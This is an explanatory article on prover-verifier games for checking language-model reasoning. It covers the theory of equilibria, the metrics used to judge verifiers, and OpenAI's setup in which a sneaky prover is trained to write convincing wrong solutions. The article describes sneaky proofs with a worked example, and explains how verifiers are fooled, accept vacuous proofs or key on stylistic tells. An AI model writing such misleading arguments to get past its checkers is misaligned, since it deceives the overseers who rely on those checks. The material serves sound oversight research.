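# Prover-verifier games and the risk of verifiers that accept sneaky or vacuous proofs

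## The game, its players and the two ways a verifier can fail

A prover-verifier game trains two machine-learning models together so that one learns to write solutions the other can check. The *prover* writes a solution or proof and tries to get the verifier to accept it. The *verifier*, usually a much smaller model, reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the answer is to be correct. Interest in the game comes mostly from AI safety. Language models write long chains of reasoning that people have little time to read, and if a problem is hard enough, the reader could not have solved it alone. A weak judge then has to decide when to trust a stronger model, which training may have pushed towards writing whatever the judge tends to accept.

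A *sneaky proof* is an argument for a wrong answer, made to win acceptance. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example from a puzzle that asks for the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is therefore 3 × 3 = 9 and her father 5 × 9 = 45. A prover that OpenAI had trained to mislead wrote instead that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first applies the father's multiple of five to Shawna, so a judge who checks only the arithmetic will accept the solution. Earlier in training, the prover had claimed that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that anyone who knows the times tables would catch.

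### From interactive proofs to trained models

The idea predates language models. In the mid-1980s, complexity theorists began to treat a proof as an exchange between two parties, called an *interactive proof system*. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an honest verifier that can do only a limited amount of work. Suppose the claim is that 8,633 is not a prime number. Finding a factor takes a search, but once the prover names 89 and 97, the verifier only has to multiply them. If 8,633 were prime, no prover could find two smaller whole numbers that pass this check.

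Two properties make such a system useful. It is *complete* if some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. (The theory usually tolerates a small probability of error.)

In the classical setting, a person designs the verifier's procedure and proves that it is sound. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn such a procedure. They trained the verifier to answer a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the truth. The players therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

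Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using provers and verifiers from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. Their verifier judges whether a proposed solution is correct, where it had previously answered the question itself. They also split the prover into two roles, and later work has kept the split. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a separate model solve the problems and two "translators", one faithful and one sneaky, write the proofs.

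### Helpful and sneaky, complete and sound

Kirchner and colleagues call the verifier's score for a solution its *convincingness*. Training rewards the *helpful prover* for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the *sneaky prover* for solutions that are incorrect and convincing. Training alternates between the provers and the verifier, which learns from the solutions of both. The sneaky prover is included so that the verifier trains on wrong solutions built to look right. Ordinary mistakes are often easy to spot, so training on them alone would not prepare the verifier for these.

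The game requires an answer key, which the verifier does not see. A person or program must use the key to establish which solutions are correct before either role can be rewarded. In the OpenAI work, a computer algebra program did this by comparing each final answer with the known one.

The verifier gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues define the two properties as follows.

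- **Completeness:** for every problem $x$, the helpful prover's solution $h(x)$ is correct, and $v(x,h(x)) = 1$.
- **Soundness:** for every prover $s$ in the same model family as the helpful one, and every problem $x$, if $s(x)$ is incorrect then $v(x,s(x)) = 0$.

These definitions differ from the classical ones. Completeness now requires the helpful prover to be right every time as well as to be believed. Soundness is narrower because it covers only provers of the family under study, so a verifier could satisfy it and still be fooled by a larger model of another kind. Kirchner and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a verifier only has to resist the class of models from which one actually takes answers. Anil and colleagues hoped for a protocol that would also carry over to provers stronger than any in training.

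Completeness and soundness together make up *checkability*, which is always relative to a given verifier. No neural network achieves either property perfectly, so researchers measure rates instead. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions but few wrong solutions from adversaries with a limited training budget. This last criterion is the weakest, because a low rate of accepted errors shows only that the verifier resists the attacks that were tried.

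*Legibility* is a broader notion. It is how easily a reader, human or model, can tell from a solution whether it is correct. A legible solution need not show how the model reached its answer. A prover might find 45 by some opaque internal route and then write out the two multiplications, and the text would still be legible. Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility to people by how accurately they judged solutions under a time limit, which they acknowledge is one measure among many. They also found a *legibility tax*, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct.

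### What counts as a settled game

Theorists describe the outcome of a game by its equilibria. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Training a prover and verifier to reach a Nash equilibrium isn't enough, because some equilibria are useless. For example, a verifier that ignores every proof and a prover that writes noise are in equilibrium, because the verifier gains nothing by starting to read noise and the prover gains nothing by writing real proofs that the verifier won't read.

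In a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium*, the verifier commits to its strategy first, assuming that the prover will then respond as well as it can. If the verifier commits to accepting only solutions whose steps are valid, the prover's best response is to write a correct solution where one exists. Provided a sound checking rule is available to the verifier, using it now beats ignoring the proof, because the verifier's choice takes the prover's reaction into account. Anil and colleagues worked through eight orders of play and found that most lead to bad outcomes.

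### Fooled, or uninformative

A verifier can fail by being *fooled*. It catches many errors, but its checks have a gap that lets a sneaky proof through. For example, a verifier that checks the arithmetic but never compares the numbers with the wording of the question would accept 75 as the father's age. This is a failure of soundness, but the verifier's verdicts still carry some information, at least on solutions that weren't designed to exploit the gap.

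The other kind of failure is an *uninformative verdict*, one that does not depend on whether the solution is correct. The simplest case is a verifier that accepts everything. A verifier may also ignore the proof and guess from the question, so that its answers are no better than they would be without a prover. Or it may respond to something in the text that happens to go with correctness but is no evidence for it. Anil and colleagues call this the prover's "tell", a term from card games. Kirchner and colleagues describe how one could arise in their set-up. The helpful prover is mostly right and the sneaky prover mostly wrong, so if the two write in recognisably different formats, a verifier can score well by learning to recognise which prover wrote the solution. *Separability* is how easily the two provers can be told apart by surface style alone.

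A verifier can also accept a *vacuous proof*, which gives no evidence for its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues give an example from early in training. The problem asks how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after Alex has sold 60% of them. The verifier gave a high score to a solution that discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade", pressure from Alex's relatives and fate, but never reaches the correct answer of 48.

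That accepted wrong answer could mean that the verifier has a gap or that it is not checking at all. To tell which, we have to see how it scores other solutions, including correct ones. The two failures also need different remedies. OpenAI reports that a trick that fools the verifier in one round stops working in the next, after the wrong solutions are added to the verifier's training data. But more data of the same sort may not help a verifier that has learned to recognise the author by style. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such data are useless for making the verifier more robust, though they offer this as a hypothesis.

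### Why a high score can mean nothing

An uninformative verifier can score well on some measures. If a verifier accepts all of 100 solutions, 50 of which are correct, its *recall*, the share of correct solutions that it accepts, is 100%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, is also 100%. Its *precision*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 50%. If 90 of the 100 solutions were correct, the same verifier would have a precision of 90%, but its verdict would still be uninformative, because a solution would have a 90% chance of being correct both before and after it.

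For comparison, a hypothetical verifier that does check, though imperfectly, accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Accuracy in the table is the share of all verdicts that are right.

| Verifier | Correct solutions in 100 | Accepted: correct + wrong | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 + 50 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
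| Accepts everything | 90 | 90 + 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Checks imperfectly | 50 | 40 + 5 | 80% | 10% | 89% | 85% |
| Checks imperfectly | 90 | 72 + 1 | 80% | 10% | 99% | 81% |

When 90 of the 100 solutions are correct, the verifier that accepts everything has higher accuracy than the real checker, 90% against 81%. Its precision, also 90%, is higher than the real checker's precision on the evenly split set. Accuracy and precision alone cannot show that a verifier works, because both depend on the share of correct solutions in the test.

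Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the share of correct solutions in the test set, and recall minus the false positive rate is a fair summary of the two. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this difference, known in diagnostic testing as Youden's J, for choosing among language models that act as judges. On either set, it is 0 for the verifier that accepts everything and 0.7 for the imperfect checker. The paper also shows that J is the fraction of a real difference in quality that appears in the judge's results. If a prover improves from 50 correct solutions out of 100 to 90, the number the imperfect checker accepts rises from 45 to 73. That rise of 28 is 0.7 of the true rise of 40. The verifier that accepts everything accepts 100 both times, so its results show no improvement.

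The verdicts of a verifier that accepts everything can't be corrected afterwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction from the statistics of screening tests, which subtracts the false positive rate from the share of accepted solutions and divides the result by Youden's J. This recovers the true share for the imperfect checker on the even set, (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.7 = 0.5, but gives 0/0, which is undefined, for the verifier that accepts everything.

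Real judges come close to this. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those two rates would score about 91% accuracy, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by approving everything. The study covered a single task and models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exact rates will not carry over to newer systems. But the judges made these errors when nobody was trying to fool them, so a sneaky prover would have needed very little effort to get past them.

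Anil and colleagues aim for a verifier whose precision no prover can bring below 100%. At that level, precision and false positive rate are interchangeable measures, because perfect precision and a false positive rate of zero both mean that the verifier accepts no wrong answer. Every trained verifier falls short of that level, where the two measures are no longer equivalent, as the table shows.

Even the better measures fail when the verifier tells the provers apart by a superficial cue. Suppose the helpful prover always ends with "Therefore" and the sneaky prover with "Hence", and the verifier has learned only this difference. On a balanced test with those two provers, its recall is 100%, its false positive rate is 0% and its Youden's J is 1, the maximum. If the sneaky prover then switches to "Therefore", the false positive rate rises to 100%. For this reason, Anil and colleagues don't judge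 a verifier by its accuracy during training. They freeze the verifier, continue optimising the prover or its messages against it, and then count how many wrong answers it accepts.

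## Which orders of play lead to a verifier that ignores the proof

Anil and colleagues developed their theory for the simplest form of the game, in which the prover sends one message about a yes-or-no problem and the verifier answers. They kept the rewards fixed and varied which player commits to a strategy first and whether the players see the problem before or after they commit. Only two of the eight possible orders rule out a verifier that ignores the proof.

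### The game and its two losses

Each problem instance $x$ has a correct answer $f(x)$, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover's strategy $p$ assigns a message to every instance, and the prover always argues for "yes". The verifier has a set of fixed rules, each of which maps an instance and a message to "yes" or "no". Its strategy $v$ is a weighted mixture of these rules, and its score $v(x,p(x))$ is the probability it gives to "yes", which equals the total weight on the rules that answer "yes". Both players have constant strategies available: the prover can send the same message every time, and the verifier can always answer "yes" or always answer "no".

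Each player minimises an average loss. Writing $P_v(1)$ for the verifier's score and $P_v(0)$ for one minus the score, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_v(f(x))\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_v(1)\right].$$

Suppose the score is 0.8 and losses are measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2. If the correct answer is "yes", each player loses 0.32 bits and both would gain from a higher score. If the correct answer is "no", the prover still loses 0.32 bits but the verifier loses 2.32, so the verifier would gain from a lower score. The prover's loss is infinite at a score of 0, and much of what follows depends on this.

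The theorems assume that at least one of the verifier's rules is complete and sound, so they don't apply to a verifier too weak to run such a rule.

### Eight orders of play

A player commits when it fixes its strategy, which for a neural network means its weights. The "instance" in the table below is the problem together with its correct answer. For each order of play, Anil and colleagues ask whether being at an equilibrium is *necessary* for a protocol to be complete and sound (every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium) and whether it is *sufficient* (every equilibrium is complete and sound). If it is sufficient, a training run that settles at an equilibrium has succeeded.

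| Order of events | Equilibrium necessary? | Equilibrium sufficient? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players at once, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Instance, then both players at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
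| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

By this count, sound and complete protocols are equilibria in three of the eight orders.

The *trivial verifier* accounts for half the table. In these four orders, the verifier knows the instance before it chooses a strategy. If the answer to that instance is "yes", the constant rule "always answer yes" has zero loss without using a proof. The rule would be useless on other instances, but the verifier's loss doesn't cover them. A verifier that checked the proof would also have zero loss, so nothing in the game favours the good protocol over the constant rule. The good protocol is still not excluded, despite the "No" in the table.

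### Why a prover that commits first withholds information

In the order "prover, verifier, instance", the verifier must handle many instances, but a different failure appears. Anil and colleagues prove this with a simplified version of the *binary erasure channel*, which in information theory is a line that either delivers a bit intact or loses it. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the input is 1. The verifier's rules use only the message.

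The prover has two strategies. The informative one sends message 0 on input 0 and message 1 on input 1. The silent one sends message 2 on both inputs. The verifier can mix three rules: $v_1$ answers "yes" only to message 1, $v_2$ always answers "no", and $v_3$ always answers "yes".

Suppose the prover commits to the informative strategy. The verifier then puts all its weight on $v_1$ and is right every time. The prover's loss is

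$$\tfrac12(-\log_2 0) + \tfrac12(-\log_2 1) = \infty.$$

(The printed proof has $v_2$ in this line, but the values are those of $v_1$.) If the prover commits to silence, the messages carry no information, so the verifier does best by splitting its weight evenly between $v_2$ and $v_3$, which gives every input a score of 0.5. The prover's loss is then $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. This is better than an infinite loss, so a prover that moves first chooses silence.

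This example shows that a prover-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete and sound protocol (Theorem 1). The complete and sound pair is not an equilibrium, and the pair that is one lacks at least one of these properties. Anil and colleagues call the failure *flood-the-zone*, after the disinformation tactic of putting out so much rubbish that people give up on finding out what is true.

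The reason is more general than the example. Consider a verifier that can learn only from the message and that responds as well as possible. For each message $m$ it outputs $q(m)$, the share of "yes" instances among those that produce $m$. Whatever the prover does, these scores average out to the base rate $\pi$, the overall share of "yes" instances. The prover can spread the scores out but can't raise their average, and spreading them out hurts, because the negative logarithm is convex:

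$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(m)] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}[q(m)] \;=\; -\log \pi.$$

A silent prover reaches this lower bound exactly. If the prover instead sent messages that moved half the scores from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other half to 0.1, its loss would rise from 1 bit to 1.74 bits, because lowering a score to 0.1 adds far more loss than raising one to 0.9 removes.

Economists call this problem *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender commits in advance to what it will reveal and a rational receiver then acts on it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that Bayes's law fixes only the average of the receiver's beliefs. If the sender's payoff is a concave function of those beliefs, the sender cannot gain by revealing information. Alonso and Câmara restate this result in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* for players who share a prior belief. The prover's payoff here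 is the logarithm of the score, which is concave.

Flood-the-zone depends on the loss function as well as on the order of play. If the prover's reward were the verifier's score, the average reward would be $\pi$ under every strategy, so a prover that moved first would do equally well with proofs or noise. If the reward were the square of the score, which is convex, full disclosure would give the highest average reward.

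### When an uninformative score becomes blanket acceptance

With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" instances, the verifier that learns nothing outputs 0.5, which becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. This verifier accepts everything if the threshold is 0.4 and nothing if it is 0.6. The base rate can have the same effect. With a silent prover and a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts everything when 90% of instances are "yes", as with the verifier that approved all 100 solutions, and nothing when 10% are. The verifier has learned equally little from the proofs in all of these cases, so rejecting everything is as much a sign of an ignored proof as accepting everything.

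A threshold can also change what a leading prover should do, if the prover's reward depends on the final decision and not on the score. Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge wants the just verdict. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. If the prosecutor reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. The prosecutor can instead commit to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and a judge who convicts at those odds convicts 60 people, although everyone knows that only 30 are guilty.

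In prover-verifier terms, the judge's recall is 100% and the false positive rate is 43%. The verdict is informative, since everyone the judge acquits is innocent, but half of the convictions are wrong. A prover that moves first against a verifier with a hard threshold will therefore stay silent if the base rate already meets the threshold, and otherwise will mix in as many false claims as it can while the verifier still accepts.

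### Simultaneous play and the coordination problem

If both players commit to their strategies at the same time, before the instance is chosen, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 3). The verifier already has a loss of zero, so it has no reason to change. The prover can already get every true "yes" accepted, and soundness means no message would get a false "yes" accepted.

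The converse fails because of the *coordination problem*, the equilibrium in which the prover writes noise and the verifier ignores it. In the erasure example, the prover always sends message 2 and the verifier scores every message 0.5. If only the prover changed, sending message 1 on the "yes" inputs, its score would still be 0.5. If only the verifier changed, treating message 1 as a proof, it would never receive that message.

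The same thing happens in what economists call *cheap talk*, where a sender with private information can send any message without directly affecting its own payoff. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) notes that such games always have "babbling" equilibria, in which the message doesn't depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's action doesn't depend on the message.

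Anil and colleagues nevertheless trained their networks towards a Nash equilibrium, because the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium often take a lot of computation. This was possible because every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of their game is also a Nash equilibrium (a corollary of Theorems 2 and 3). They planned to find a Nash equilibrium and then test whether it was one of the good ones. Their two tests with a frozen verifier correspond to the two good orders in the table. Training the prover further matches "verifier, prover, instance", and optimising a separate message for each problem matches "verifier, instance, prover".

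They also used some tricks to reduce the coordination problem. They updated the verifier several times for every update of the prover, which they found especially helpful for stopping the verifier from ignoring messages early in training. They also trained the prover on the problem itself before the game started, so that its first messages already contained features that correlate with the correct answer. They describe these tricks as helpful but not essential.

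### Verifier first

If the verifier commits before the prover moves and before the instance is chosen, an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol (Theorem 2). Necessity follows by the same argument as for simultaneous play. For sufficiency, suppose the verifier puts some weight on a flawed rule. If the rule is incomplete, no message can convince it on some "yes" instance. If the rule is unsound, some message fools it on a "no" instance, and the prover will find that message because it responds as well as it can. In both cases the verifier's loss is above zero. Moving all its weight to the complete and sound rule would reduce the loss to zero, so the flawed mixture was not an equilibrium.

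The same argument rules out ignoring the proof. In the erasure example, a verifier that ignores messages has a loss of 1 bit. If it commits to $v_1$ instead, the prover's best reply on a "yes" input is to send message 1, and the verifier's loss falls to zero.

The proof does not address a problem with perfectly sound verifiers. Such a verifier gives every "no" instance a score of 0, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it sends. Taken literally, this means the prover has no reason to send a valid proof even on "yes" instances. The argument holds if the prover learns the instance before it replies, because its loss then depends on that instance alone. In the order of play where the prover must choose a strategy for all instances together, the verifier's scores have to stay slightly above 0 for the prover's preferences to make sense.

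In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) raise a larger objection. The theorem assumes a deterministic rule that never accepts a false claim. This confines the method to the complexity class NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast procedure can check. Interactive proofs that allow a small chance of error can handle a much wider range of problems. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore count a protocol as valid if its worst error rate on "yes" instances and its worst error rate on "no" instances add up to less than 1, and they argue that the link between equilibria and good protocols fails under this looser standard.

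The paper's counterexample has inputs 0 to 3, and the correct answer is "yes" for the odd ones. The verifier always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts message 3. If the prover sends 1 on odd inputs and 0 on even ones, every true claim is accepted. None of the strategies available to the prover can get a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the protocol is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because on input 2 the prover could raise its chance of getting the false claim accepted from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending message 2 instead.

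Hammond and Adam-Day also claim the reverse, that an equilibrium of this game can be invalid, but their calculation doesn't support it. In their proposed equilibrium, the prover sends message 3 on input 3. They also list a strategy that differs only in sending message 1 on that input, and every mixture of the verifier's rules accepts message 1. The prover would switch to that strategy, so the proposed pair is not an equilibrium.

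The concern behind the claim is still reasonable, because an average loss weights each instance by how often it occurs. A verifier that cannot be perfect may therefore do badly on rare instances to do better on common ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* replaces the averages with worst cases. The verifier minimises the sum of its worst error on "yes" instances and its worst error on "no" instances, while the prover minimises the first error minus the second. In a version of the game where the two players can exchange several messages, a protocol is then valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium (Theorem 8). This restores the correspondence between equilibria and valid protocols, but worst cases are harder to obtain from a training set than averages because they require an extra search for the hardest inputs.

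The "verifier first" rule also does not hold for every game with a prover. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) analyses a debate in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The right equilibrium in this game has the prover leading. The soundness proof has to construct an estimator that needs little more computation than the prover, and it does this by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which is possible only once the prover is fixed. But the estimator is the prover's opponent in a zero-sum game, not the judge. A fixed procedure that can consult human judgement decides the payoffs. That procedure is part of the rules, so in that sense it is settled before either debater moves, much as in the good orders of Anil and colleagues.

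### What gradient descent finds

An equilibrium is of little use if training never reaches it, so Anil and colleagues study whether training does so on a fuller version of the erasure channel, with several erasure messages instead of one and a prover that can randomise. The prover cannot send message 1 on a "no" input or message 0 on a "yes" input, but it can send an erasure on either. Message 1 therefore proves that the input is a "yes", and a prover that sends message 0 admits that the input is a "no".

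Since the erasure messages all work alike, the proof treats them as a single message 2. Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends the proof on a "yes" input, and $b$ the probability that it confesses on a "no" input. The verifier gives scores $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ to the three messages. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that its scores are always the best response to the prover's current behaviour. It also adds *label smoothing*, a small penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps scores away from exactly 0 and 1. The scores are then

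$$q_1=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda},\qquad q_0=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda},\qquad q_2=\frac{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}{(2-a-b)(1+2\lambda)}.$$

Without smoothing, these would be 1 for a proof, 0 for a confession and, for an erasure, the share of erasures that come from "yes" inputs. Up to a factor of 2, the prover's loss is

$$a\log\frac{1}{q_1} + b\log\frac{1}{q_0} + (2-a-b)\log\frac{1}{q_2}, \quad \text{written } \mathcal{L} \text{ below.}$$

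In simultaneous play, the prover treats the scores as fixed when it computes its gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \log q_2-\log q_1 < 0,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \log q_2-\log q_0 > 0.$$

Gradient descent therefore raises $a$ and lowers $b$. The prover sends more proofs because a proof scores higher than an erasure, and it confesses less because an erasure scores higher than a confession. As $a$ approaches 1, almost all the remaining erasures come from "no" inputs, and the score of an erasure falls to that of a confession. The process ends with a proof on every "yes" input and a verifier that accepts only proofs. This is Theorem 4, which holds from any starting point where the prover sends every permitted message with positive probability.

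When the prover leads, its gradient also has to include the effect of its own behaviour on the scores. With natural logarithms and $u = (1-b)/(1-a+\lambda(2-a-b))$, the derivative for $a$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -\log(1+u) + u.$$

The first term is the derivative from simultaneous play, written in terms of $u$. The second is the verifier's reaction. Because $\log(1+u)$ is smaller than $u$ when $u$ is positive, the derivative for $a$ changes from negative to positive, and gradient descent lowers $a$. The derivative for $b$ stays positive. Both probabilities fall to zero, and the prover ends up sending only erasures (Theorem 5).

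Some numbers help to show why the two theorems disagree. Take a prover that never confesses ($b=0$) and leave out the smoothing:

| Share of "yes" inputs on which the prover sends a proof | Score of a proof | Score of an erasure | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.19 bits |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.90 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If the prover always stays silent, its average loss is 1 bit. In every row, a prover with a "yes" input gets a higher score from a proof than from an erasure, so a prover that takes the scores as given keeps moving down the table. Each step makes the verifier more likely to read an erasure as a "no", and the prover's average loss rises because it still needs erasures on "no" inputs. With smoothing, the final loss is finite, about 2.3 bits for $\lambda = 0.05$, but more than twice the loss from silence. The good protocol emerges because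 the prover doesn't anticipate how sending proofs on "yes" inputs will reduce its chances on "no" inputs.

The order of play in these theorems differs from the speed of learning. The verifier adapts fully to the prover both when the prover moves first and when the verifier learns faster, but the prover's update accounts for this adaptation only when the prover moves first. Standard training, in which each network follows its own gradient, leaves it out. To aim directly for a verifier-leading equilibrium, Hammond and Adam-Day describe nearly the opposite schedule, in which the prover learns faster and the verifier's update includes a term for the prover's reaction. Anil and colleagues also report in their summary table that gradient descent converges locally for the two verifier-first orders, but they print no proof.

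The same mechanism appears outside this toy problem, in a recent economic model. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a cheap-talk game in which the sender is a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. The sender observes a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver, who knows the sender's current strategy, picks an action as close to that number as possible. The sender learns only from its own payoffs and ignores how changing its message in one situation affects its payoff in another. The prover's gradient in Theorem 4 omits the same effect. When both players want the same action, learning escapes babbling even if it starts there. In the baseline setting, every stable outcome achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

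When the sender prefers higher actions than the receiver does, no stable outcome exists. In simulations, the sender keeps inflating its reports and the receiver keeps discounting them, though the reports still convey a lot of information. This cycle is a reason for caution about Theorem 4, whose prover also has a conflict of interest on half of its inputs. Training in Theorem 4 converges because the rules prevent the prover from sending message 1 on a "no" input, whereas a cheap-talk sender can always send any message.

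A language model can likewise write any text about any problem, including a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so only the verifier's own checking can make a valid proof hard to imitate. Anil and colleagues present their restriction as a simplified stand-in for the assumption that a sound check exists, but Theorem 4 takes the restriction as given and doesn't show that a verifier would learn such a check from scratch. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's language-model training, where Kirchner and colleagues took inspiration from this game but optimised different losses, which they say converge better in practice.

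## What the helpful-and-sneaky game guarantees, and under which assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem for their version of the game, in which the verifier judges equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions. Like the verifier-first result of Anil and colleagues, the theorem links equilibria to completeness and soundness. But the proof needs assumptions that trained language models don't meet. It also defines correctness by the final answer alone, so a verifier can satisfy the theorem and still accept vacuous proofs.

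### What each player gains

Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the final answer in solution $z$ matches the known answer to problem $x$, and 0 otherwise. The verifier's score should equal $c$, and its utility is

$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[l(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[l(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x)))\big],$$

where $h$ is the helpful prover, $s$ is the sneaky prover, and the loss $l$ is zero if the score equals $c$ and positive otherwise. The logarithmic loss of Anil and colleagues is one example.

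The provers share a combined reward:

$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x)))\big].$$

The second input to $r$ records whether a solution is *role-aligned*, which means right if it comes from the helpful prover and wrong if it comes from the sneaky one. The function $r$ must meet two conditions:

- **Alignment condition:** $r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0)$ for all scores $v_1$ and $v_2$. Any role-aligned solution earns more than any misaligned one, however convincing.
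- **Convincingness condition:** if $v_1 > v_2$, then $r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1)$. Among role-aligned solutions, the more convincing one earns more.

A simple reward that meets both conditions is the verifier's score for a role-aligned solution and −2 for a misaligned one. Suppose the verifier gives 0.9 to the incorrect solution that puts Shawna's father's age at 75. The sneaky prover would receive 0.9 for writing it, while the helpful prover would receive −2. If the sneaky prover wrote the correct answer, 45, it would receive −2 even if the verifier gave it a perfect score.

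### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem assumes that a prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. It also assumes that every problem occurs with positive probability and has at least one right and one wrong solution. Under these assumptions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they and some sneaky prover form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

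If a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness, they form an equilibrium with any sneaky prover that writes a wrong solution to each problem. The helpful prover already earns $r(1,1)$, the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns $r(0,1)$, because a sound verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0. Switching to another wrong solution would earn it the same, and switching to a right one would earn less by the alignment condition. The verifier cannot improve either, because its loss is already zero.

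To prove the converse, Kirchner and colleagues start from an equilibrium and assume the verifier's loss is zero. They then show that any failure of completeness or soundness leads to a contradiction.

1. Suppose the helpful prover gets some problem wrong. It could switch to a right solution on that problem alone, and its reward would rise by the alignment condition. It was therefore not responding as well as it could.
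2. Suppose the helpful prover is right but the verifier's score is below 1. The verifier's loss is then above zero. (The printed proof considers only a score of exactly 0, but the argument covers any score below 1.)
3. Suppose some wrong solution has a score above 0. The sneaky prover could switch to it. If its current solution is wrong, that solution has a score of 0, because the verifier's loss is zero, and the switch pays by the convincingness condition. If its current solution is right, the switch pays by the alignment condition.

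Soundness requires the verifier to give a score of 0 to every wrong solution that anyone could write, because each one is the output of some mapping. Any solution the verifier accepts is therefore certain to be correct. Completeness only requires the verifier to accept the one solution that the helpful prover writes for each problem. It may reject other correct solutions, so a rejected solution isn't necessarily wrong.

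### Where the proof breaks

Steps 1 and 3 change a prover's solution to one problem without changing its others. A neural network can't always do this, because an update that changes one answer may change others. Suppose there are two equally likely problems, the reward is the simple one above, and the sneaky prover has only two strategies. The cautious strategy writes wrong solutions to both problems, and the verifier gives both a score of 0. The risky strategy fools the verifier completely on one problem but gives the right answer to the other. The cautious strategy gets an average reward of 0 and the risky one gets (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the sneaky prover chooses the cautious one. The verifier's loss is zero and the players are in equilibrium, even though the risky strategy would fool the verifier on one problem. Step 3 fails because the sneaky prover can't fool the verifier on that problem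 and still give a wrong answer to the other.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models cover only a subset of all mappings and choose their words partly at random. The restriction to a subset breaks the proof, but the randomness does little harm by itself, since a prover free to choose any distribution over solutions would put all its probability on those with the highest reward.

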